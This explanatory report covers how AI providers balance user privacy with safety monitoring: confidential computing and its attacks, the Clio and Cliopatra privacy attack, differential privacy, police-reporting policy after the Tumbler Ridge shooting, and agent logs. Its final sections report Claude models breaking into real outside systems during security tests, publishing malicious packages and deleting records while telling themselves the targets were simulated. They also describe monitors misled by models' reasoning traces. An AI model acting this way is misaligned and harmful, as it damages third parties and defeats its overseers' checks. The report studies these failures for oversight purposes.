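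The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record memory traffic inside recent Intel and AMD servers and recover the keys that sign attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Most criminals do not have that access, but staff of the company that owns the data centre can, and the technology is supposed to keep them out.

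Attestation also can't show that a program is good. If nobody outside the provider has examined the scanner, the bank can learn from a matching measurement only that the scanner hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

With ordinary ZDR, a prompt is readable on the provider's machines while the model processes it. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to prevent this by keeping prompts and answers inside "attested confidential environments" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI introduced it at its developer conference on 29 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it.

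The test is at an early stage. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, participating customers, launch date or price. The project's lead called it a first step and said OpenAI was adding confidential computing capacity in order to expand, so a shortage of suitable hardware may be one of the limits.

OpenAI sells Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as two parts of one package. In principle they fit together, because a scanner can run inside the same kind of protected area as the model and release only a category and a severity. Sai Deep Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this work, argues for this general approach in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. According to the talk's abstract, encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and can give better guarantees than a policy alone.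 The abstract also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

Updates show why these difficulties are hard to solve through engineering. Each time the provider retrains the scanner's classifier, the measurement changes. If the bank has to approve every new version, it may run a classifier with a known weakness for days. If it accepts new versions automatically, a provider could send it a scanner that copies the text out. Apple's public list is a compromise between the two, since researchers can at least discover a bad version afterwards. But publishing the classifier would give attackers a copy to practise on, which is less of a problem for the rest of Apple's server software.

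### Studying groups of conversations

A provider that can read its users' text can still limit what its staff see by showing them only patterns across many conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
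3. The system drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For some of its published statistics on economic use, Anthropic has required at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check removes descriptions that might still identify someone, and staff then browse what is left.

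On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that Clio can describe what people generally use a model for, but weaker evidence about misuse, which is rare and which people try to hide.

Clio helped uncover coordinated abuse by a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. Anthropic removed the accounts, so somebody must have been able to trace the pattern back to them, and the analysis was then no longer purely about groups.

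Clio's privacy steps are sensible precautions, but none guarantees privacy. In Cliopatra, an attack published in 2026, the attacker plants conversations written so that Clio will group them with a victim's. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who knew only the victim's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the victim's medical history from Clio's output 39% of the time. The minimum group size didn't prevent this, because the attacker supplied the rest of the group.

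### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other does not. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

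Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Any result the procedure publishes would have been almost as likely without that person's data. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 they are equal, so the result reveals nothing about the person, but it also can't depend on anybody's data. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

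Suppose a rival thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular person has asked a chatbot about a merger, and then sees the published statistics. The table shows the most the rival's estimate could rise if δ is zero.

| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

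A company that advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore promised very little. The customer also needs to know what counts as one person's data. If the limit applies to each conversation separately and ten conversations mention the same merger, their combined ε can be ten times as large. At ε = 1 for each conversation, the rival's estimate could in theory rise to the value in the table's last row. A bank that sends 600,000 prompts a month needs a limit that covers the whole account.

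The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. A provider publishing how many users asked about a topic can add noise with a typical size of about 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count would typically be off by about 10. That error hardly matters if the true count is 40,000, but it makes the published count useless if the true count is three.

Google researchers applied this to chatbot conversations in 2025 with a system called Urania. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, then counts keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts. A model writes each group's description using only those keywords. Cliopatra's method of planting text to pull a victim's words into a description can then succeed only with a probability limited by ε and δ. The descriptions lose detail because rare words and small groups disappear.

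Methods that hide small groups also hide a lone attacker. Differential privacy guarantees that no one account noticeably changes the result, whether the account belongs to a criminal or a patient. A provider can use these methods to learn that many users have started asking about a new kind of fraud, and then write a classifier for it. But it can't use them to identify which account to close, so they are no substitute for a scanner that examines each customer's traffic.

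### If the customer is the offender

Anthropic says EFS offers "the best of both worlds", the privacy of ZDR and the safety of monitoring over time. This claim is closest to true when the customer is honest. A bank, for example, wants to find out if an employee is misusing a model, employs investigators, and can look at more evidence than the provider can.

But if the China-based studio that ran thousands of fake personas on dating apps had been an EFS customer, the Safety Case would have gone to the studio itself. The alert would have shown the operators which conversations the scanner had flagged and helped them avoid detection next time. Anthropic would have known that something was wrong, but not what. It could have demanded an explanation, but the studio could have described its product as role-play.

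None of the accounts of EFS explains what happens if a customer replies falsely or not at all. Anthropic still has the alert, the billing data and the power to close the account, and repeated alerts with implausible explanations would presumably count against a customer. OpenAI's design depends less on the customer's honesty, because OpenAI decides whether to act. But it must base that decision on a category and a severity, so it will sometimes suspend an innocent customer or leave a guilty one alone.

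Vetting reduces the problem, because both systems are for organisations the provider has approved, and a studio of that kind might not have passed. But the platform that helped scientists reach Claude from unsupported regions did so through a ZDR service, so approving the direct customer isn't enough. Many of Anthropic's customers are software companies with users of their own. One of them, the coding-agent company Cognition, welcomed EFS because its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". Anthropic then has to rely on Cognition to trace an alert to the person responsible.

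### If a thief is using the account

EFS sends the alert about a stolen key to the bank, which is best placed to act because it can cancel the key at once. EFS also covers requests that the bank's own logs miss, because the service records every request made under the bank's name, including those from outside the bank's network.

Periodic scans can be too slow to stop an attack. Anthropic has not said how often they run, but suppose they started once every 24 hours. A three-hour attack like that of the ShinyHunters affiliates, starting at a random time, would end before the next scan began in 21 cases out of 24. With hourly scans, the bank would get its alert during the attack, but someone would have to be on duty to read it. The seven-day limit for a reply suits an investigation but is too long for an emergency. Real-time classifiers still run between scans, so the scanner is a second chance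 to catch what they miss.

Storing each customer's records separately also hides attacks that span several customers. If the attacker who splits a plan across four requests sends each one with a key stolen from a different company, each company's storage holds only one harmless-looking request. A scanner limited to one company's storage then detects the plan no better than it would under ZDR. The French-speaking hacktivist rotated among stolen keys in a similar way.

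A provider with one central log could link the four requests. Under EFS, Anthropic would need to find the link in its metadata, such as related network addresses, or let the scanner export data that can be compared across stores. Anthropic hasn't described such an export, and one detailed enough to match requests would also reveal more about their contents. Neither company has published how much detection it loses this way, but the loss could be large when an attacker has many stolen keys.

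### Correcting mistakes nobody at the provider can see

Suppose the bank has 2,000 sessions a day and the scanner wrongly flags 0.05% of them. The bank's staff would have one false case a day to clear, which is manageable. At 0.5% they would have ten, each with a seven-day deadline, and after a few weeks they might start closing cases without much thought. Help Net Security warned in September that customers now had to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has a team for such work, but a 20-person company that handles medical or legal files may not.

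Under OpenAI's system, a wrong flag may also lead to action against the account. The Indian Express noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives, beyond saying that customers could share content in an appeal. This may not help a law firm, because the evidence that would clear it could be a client's privileged documents. Letting an independent reviewer with the right clearance examine the case and pass on only the verdict would partly solve this problem.

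The classifier also becomes harder to improve. Under EFS, Anthropic doesn't use customers' data to train models or classifiers. It can still learn from the bank's reports that, for example, half the alerts in a category were wrong, but not which wording caused the errors. It also can't fully trust the reports, because careless or dishonest customers would mark too many cases as harmless.

Anthropic can instead write artificial examples, use traffic from customers on standard terms where those terms permit, or ask companies to donate cases. But banks, hospitals and law firms write about different things from other users, and if the scanner's mistakes on their content never reach the training data, it may keep making them. The scanner would then be less accurate for private customers than for everyone else, and nobody at the provider would notice.

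### Who checks the scanner

The bank gives its most sensitive text to a program written by someone else. It needs to know that the program reports only what the provider has said it will report, and that the program is good at finding attacks. Attestation can help confirm the limits on reporting if an outsider has examined the code. Checking how well the program finds attacks requires tests with known attacks, and the bank could run a few itself by planting harmless imitations in its own traffic.

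According to DeepLearning.AI's early-September comparison, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria its software uses to classify something as an attack or unsafe. Publishing the criteria could help attackers, but keeping them private also lets a provider widen them without outsiders noticing. For example, an update could make a scanner built to find cyberattacks start flagging customers who are developing a rival model. This concern is plausible because Anthropic tried to restrict such work covertly on Fable 5.

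The companies have given customers some control. Under EFS the bank keeps audit logs of access to its storage, so it can see when the scanner opened a record but not what the scanner concluded. Attaching a key on Anthropic's platform also turns on Access Transparency, which gives the customer audit logs from Anthropic's side.

### Which customers are left out

EFS covers ordinary requests to the model through Anthropic's programming interface, but many features that store data fall outside it. The exclusions in late November were:

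| Feature or customer | Position under EFS |
|---|---|
| Batch processing (many requests submitted as one job) | Anthropic's interface refuses new batches |
| Managed Agents (agents that Anthropic hosts) | The service doesn't run sessions |
| Code execution on Anthropic's servers | Outside EFS; Anthropic keeps data for up to 30 days |
| Files uploaded for repeated use | Outside EFS; Anthropic keeps them until deletion or expiry |
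| Workspaces set up for US health-privacy law | Excluded |
| Customers on Microsoft Foundry | Not yet supported |

The danger lies in the middle two rows. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its interface to block features their arrangement doesn't cover. A developer at the bank could switch on code execution, get a normal answer and leave the bank's data on Anthropic's servers for a month. The developer might not realise this had happened, because newer versions of the web search tool use code execution by default.

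The gaps also affect oversight of agents, which Anthropic gave as one of its reasons for EFS. A company that wants to use EFS has to run its agents itself, because the system does not cover agents that Anthropic hosts.

Health organisations have a separate arrangement with Anthropic that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. This may satisfy the law, but it doesn't give hospitals the same protection that EFS gives banks.

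Cost is unlikely to keep many companies out, and eligibility matters more. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and Turow expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important, but Help Net Security noted that these were large, self-selected buyers. OpenAI limits its customer-held keys to enterprise and education workspaces that have a named account representative.

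Individual users get neither system. Private Safety Processing does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios reporting cited by The Next Web, and EFS is open only to eligible organisations. A person who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a diagnosis on a personal account therefore has weaker protection than a bank employee who asks about a spreadsheet. Apple and Meta built their private clouds for ordinary phone users, so the technology does not require excluding them. But those services handle much narrower tasks than a frontier model does, and a consumer has no security team to receive the alert.

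## Deciding when staff may read a conversation or report it

AI providers keep the conversations of individual users and many businesses on servers where provider staff could read them. Each provider has to decide who may open a conversation and what to do if the reader finds something alarming.

### From a flag to a human reader

Suppose Anthropic holds the bank's log, and a classifier flags the security team's request for exploit code. Under Anthropic's rules for covered models, an approved reviewer may then open the conversation, and that access is logged. Requiring a flag would keep staff from browsing out of curiosity, but Anthropic gives the flag only as an example of what can start a review, so the bank should ask what else can.

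The log matters because reviewers are well placed to misuse what they read. Anthropic calls its log tamper-proof and refers customers to a white paper for technical details. One common way to build such a log works like this:

1. When a reviewer opens a transcript, the server writes an entry with the reviewer's name, the time, the transcript number and the case.
2. The server calculates a fingerprint of that entry, like the one that remote attestation uses for software, and includes it in the next entry.
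3. At regular intervals it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the review team, such as an auditor.

If a reviewer deletes Tuesday's entry, Wednesday's fingerprint no longer matches. The reviewer could recalculate every later fingerprint, but the results would differ from the auditor's copy.

A log like this records only access through the controlled route. An engineer who queries the database directly may leave no entry, so the database needs its own access log. Somebody also has to check the entries, because a log does little to deter misuse by a reviewer who knows that nobody reads it.

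Copying is harder to control. Anthropic's automatic deletion after 30 days does not remove screenshots or text pasted into an email. A provider can turn off downloads and the clipboard in the review tool, show only the flagged passage at first, and display the reviewer's name faintly across the screen so that a leaked photograph can be traced. Anthropic doesn't discuss copying on its help page.

Flagged text is exempt from the 30-day deletion, so the provider may keep the bank's request for exploit code longer than the bank's ordinary traffic, even if the reviewer decides within a minute that the request was legitimate. Deleting cleared conversations on the normal schedule would fix this, but the provider would lose examples of its classifier's mistakes.

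### Reviewing consumer chats

Anthropic published these review rules for organisations that previously had zero data retention, and they don't cover personal accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the use of classifiers and human review across its services. To find some kinds of misuse, a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. An investigator can start from such a summary and open fewer full conversations.

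OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess a flagged ChatGPT conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI says reviewers have limited access and work in secure systems under confidentiality rules, but doesn't mention logging what they open. Reading the surrounding messages makes the judgement fairer but exposes more of the user's life.

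In 2025, Google's privacy notice for its Gemini app said that reviewers read some chats to improve the product as well as to check for abuse. Google kept the reviewed chats for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals. The notice warned people not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which is easier to act on than a general assurance of confidentiality.

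In these documents, OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that people may review flagged material, but neither promises to tell a user when someone has read their chat. A banned user can at least appeal. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so more than one appeal in ten succeeded. Because few banned users appealed, the figures don't show how many bans were wrong, but they do show that mistakes are common enough to need an appeals process.

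Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to improve its models and its detection of harm, even if the user has opted out of training. This provision is in the consumer privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, which ConductAtlas compares with the previous version.

### Rules for telling someone outside

OpenAI's published rule is to notify the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In August 2025, it had said only that it "may" refer such cases.

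Anthropic's July policy permits disclosure much more broadly. The company may share personal data with police or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". It may also do so to address fraud or other illegal activity, or to enforce its terms. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) already allowed voluntary disclosure where the company determined that this was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. The new text adds harm to property and illegal activity in general, and it replaces a finding of necessity with a good-faith belief based on the information available. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes this part of the revision as added clarity about when the company may share data.

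The policy covers only consumer accounts. It allows Anthropic to report a conversation but doesn't require it to, and the danger need not be imminent. A privacy policy sets the outer limit of what a company may do, and its staff may follow a much stricter rule. Users can therefore learn very little from the July text about when Anthropic would report a conversation.

**Self-harm.** In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Instead, the model points people to crisis services. If the system and human reviewers detect that a teenager is in acute distress, parents who have linked their account to the teenager's may get an alert containing only the information they need to help. In April 2026 OpenAI was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify.

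Self-harm and violence can be hard to separate because suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings (Mother Jones, 2026). A team that files a conversation under self-harm may miss a danger to other people.

Child sexual abuse material is the one area where reporting is routine, because US law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic both report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, a report may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim, and NCMEC reviews reports and sends them to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed 126,597 reports and Anthropic filed 15,079. OpenAI may file several reports about one user, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

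About five in six of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares a fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known abuse images, so a new family photograph is very unlikely to match. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued, which is more likely to flag an innocent picture. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls that earlier automated reporting flagged parents who had photographed their child in the bath.

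The figures below on requests from the police come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and *Trust & transparency* page, and from Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*. "Account details" means information such as a name or email address, and "content" means prompts and answers.

| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 requests, 7 led to disclosure | 2 requests, 2 led to disclosure | None |
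| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 requests, 146 led to disclosure | 75 requests, 62 led to disclosure | 10 requests, 1 led to disclosure |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 requests | 146 requests | 28 requests |

Requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled in six months, although they remain few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic notifies the people affected unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. Police can also ask a provider to suspend deletion of an account's data, for 90 days under US law, while they obtain a legal order to see it. The request itself does not let them read the data.

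Neither company's transparency page shows how often the company voluntarily reports violence to the police. The central issue in the Tumbler Ridge case was whether to make such a report.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

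OpenAI banned one of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT accounts in June 2025, after an automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence and human reviewers read them. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some urged the company to call, but it decided not to and contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

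In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI explained why it had not referred the account in June (O'Leary, 2026). From what it could see then, the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. It said it had since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria.

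O'Leary said OpenAI made that change "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not tell reporters exactly when it took effect. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria before February, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI rechecking those accounts. The Canadian government later asked for such a recheck, which a provider can do only if it still has the old conversations.

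The letter also disclosed a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on a review of her chat history, reports that she moved to the second account soon after the ban and got advice from ChatGPT on avoiding further flags. Until February she used the chatbot to discuss firearms, explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. The ban therefore barely interrupted her use, and OpenAI lost track of someone it had judged dangerous enough to remove. A looser referral rule would not have helped with the later messages unless somebody had connected them to her.

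Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Fortune (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

Families, survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September, which allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. No court has decided who is right. A record of who opened the case, what they recommended and who closed it would do much to resolve the dispute.

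It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. They might have done no more after a call from OpenAI. But OpenAI's reviewers had only the chats, which the officers who knew about the guns were unaware of.

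### Whether to report more cases

One argument for a lower reporting threshold is that police may have information that reviewers lack. A reviewer who sees only text can rarely establish that an attack is imminent, so a rule that requires such proof will miss people whom the police could recognise as dangerous from their own files. Violence prevention experts told Mother Jones that chatbots are far more efficient than web searches for gathering tactical information, and that their human-like engagement can feed a troubled person's planning. If the experts are right, there may be less time to intervene than before.

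*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of context. It argues that companies with a legal duty to report and too little context would report anything ambiguous to protect themselves, and the police would have to gather the missing context for every case. Most of those cases would be harmless because real attackers are so rare among users. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told CKOM that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

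False reports to police also do more damage than wrongful bans, which users can appeal, because nobody can undo an armed visit to a person in crisis. OpenAI has cited the distress of needless police involvement as a reason for caution. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma warns that biased training data could lead monitoring tools to flag minority groups disproportionately. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the same article that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Barez thinks a credible threat shows only in behaviour over several sessions, so detecting one requires a log.

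People who fear a report may stop confiding in a chatbot. Some would turn to a friend or a doctor, and others would tell nobody. This worry is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how many people would be deterred. The effect probably depends as much on what users believe about the rule as on the rule itself, so a vague policy could deter more people than a strict one they understand.

A duty to report could reduce what providers notice. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that a company required to report only the problems it discovers may choose not to look. It could adopt a design in which its staff never see the content, leaving it little to report.

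These objections are strong against automatic reporting and against a duty to report every suspicion. They are weaker against OpenAI's current policy. OpenAI says it no longer requires a named target, means and time before reporting a case, but this applies only to the few cases that trained people have already reviewed. Far fewer false alarms remain by then, and mental health experts can advise on the hard cases. The June 2025 account had already been through this review, and about a dozen people had argued over it.

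An outsider still can't tell whether the new rule works. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, the cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026) objects both to reporting every disturbing conversation and to a private threshold that nobody can examine. OpenAI could answer much of the second objection by publishing how many cases it refers, how many it considers and rejects, and how often the police find a real danger. The company would need the police's help to get the last figure, and without that figure it can't learn whether its threshold is too high or too low.

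### Altman's case for an AI privilege

*Legal privilege* lets people keep certain conversations with a lawyer, doctor or therapist out of court, even when those conversations are relevant. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a September 2025 post, Altman argued that conversations with AI should get the same kind of protection because people now take the same kinds of problems to chatbots. He said that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it.

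On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as tactical advice on weapons. OpenAI had asked the court to keep the logs sealed. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

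The proposal would appeal to someone who asks a chatbot about an addiction and later faces a custody dispute, but it has less bearing on police referrals. Privilege limits what a court can force a provider to disclose, and OpenAI was under no such compulsion in June 2025. Altman's post also made exceptions for threats to life and plans to harm others, which OpenAI could still send to human reviewers. A privilege with those exceptions could coexist with a low reporting threshold.

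Therapists also have duties that AI companies don't. They must warn potential victims of credible threats. Sharma points out that they are trained to assess danger and can lose their licence. Bryan Choi, another law professor, says the law does not recognise the same "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user, which makes it hard to hold a company liable for staying silent. A company that got the privilege without the duty to warn could keep secret a threat that a therapist would have to disclose.

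A broad privilege would also protect the provider. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing partly over what ChatGPT wrote back, and such a privilege might have kept those answers from them. If legislators create one, it should belong to the user and should not shield the provider in claims about its own product.

### Misuse by insiders

The details that make a log useful to an investigator also make it useful to a dishonest employee. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up account information on critics of the Saudi government. An AI provider's logs may be more revealing than a social network's, since people tell chatbots things they would not post.

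AI developers may also be tempted by their customers' work, since they now compete with some of those customers, particularly in research. Two disputes in 2026 showed how hard it is to dispel suspicion once a customer has typed unpublished ideas into a developer's tool.

The first concerns OpenAI's proof, published on 8 September, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*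 (2026) report the two accounts. As reported, Buckmaster's claim is about what OpenAI heard, so it could be true even if nobody there read his prompts.

The second dispute concerns Anthropic's announcement in September that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them.

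Three kinds of record bear on these disputes:

- **Access logs** would show whether any employee opened the transcripts, and when.
- **Training records** would show whether the text went into a model. For the Copenhagen team this may depend on the type of account, since Anthropic's consumer policy allows training on chats unless the user opts out.
- **Records of the research run** would show what instructions people gave the agents. These bear most directly on Mestre's suspicion, and no log of who read the transcripts could answer it.

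These records could not show what someone heard from a colleague or at a conference, which is the core of Buckmaster's complaint. They also could not prove that two groups reached the same idea independently, though an early, dated record of the provider's own work would help.

An empty access log is good evidence that nobody read a conversation only if the log records every way of reaching the text. The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows that a company can stop keeping a record without noticing. The accused company also keeps the log, but an outside examiner could check it without reading the research, because the entries need contain only names, times and transcript numbers. For the same reason, a provider can keep the entries for years after deleting the conversations. It would need to, because a researcher may not discover a rival's result until long after a 30-day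 window has closed.

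## Overseeing what the model itself does

An access log records what a provider's employees did with a customer's text. When the bank gives a job to an agent, someone must also be able to find out what the agent did, which requires a much larger record.

### What an agent's log contains

Suppose the bank's security team asks an agent to repair the flaw in its payment software. A chat log would hold what the team typed and the model's reply. The agent's log would also hold every file it opened, every command it ran and the results. That could include the whole codebase, a database password left in a settings file and some customers' records. Staff choose what to send in a chat, but most of what enters an agent's log is material the agent comes across while working, without anyone at the bank deciding to share it.

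The bank also needs this record more than it needs a chat log. If the agent reports in its last message that the flaw is fixed and all tests pass, the team can't tell from that whether the agent repaired the code or deleted the failing test. The step that matters may be one of many. In a test run described below, an Anthropic model took nearly 1,900 actions.

An agent that goes beyond its task can leave other people's secrets in the log. In another of those tests, a model collected passwords from a stranger's system and read one person's private information. Software could replace passwords with placeholders before storing the log, but that would make it harder for investigators to tell the victim which passwords to change.

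### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody involved was trying to cause harm. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine and that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

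| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Part of a simulation, until it recognised the company's name |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
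| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had kept its test logs for only 30 days, it could not have found the January break-in or notified the victim.

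The logs also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

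One test behind that conclusion used the tool results Mythos 5 had received. Investigators showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.

Investigators also restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice forbidding access cut its rate of action against the target from about 69%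 to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data.

These replays are limited evidence because they start partway through a run, when the model may just be continuing what it was already doing, and because other models graded most of the results. Asking the model directly was no more dependable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not see the reply. The logs are therefore strong evidence of what the models did but weaker evidence of why they did it.

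None of the four tests specified which systems were off limits. When investigators inserted a reminder of the permitted systems immediately before Mythos 5's next action, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped 40% of the time. A bank, or any other customer that runs agents, should therefore not expect one sentence at the start of a ten-hour task to keep an agent off forbidden systems. It would do better to block the agent's network access to those systems.

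### Whether a monitor should read the reasoning

A monitor that checks an agent can read its actions alone or its reasoning trace as well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that including the trace could work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. Models planning to cheat on a programming task often said so openly in their traces.

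The September assessment contains evidence both for and against letting monitors read a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning described them as simulated and the monitor treated them as such. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. On the internal research model's transcript, however, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions themselves, and would probably have missed the incident if the model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm it caused.

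Seeing a model's reasoning trace may also make a monitor miss more violations. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or a reason why the monitor did worse with the reasoning.

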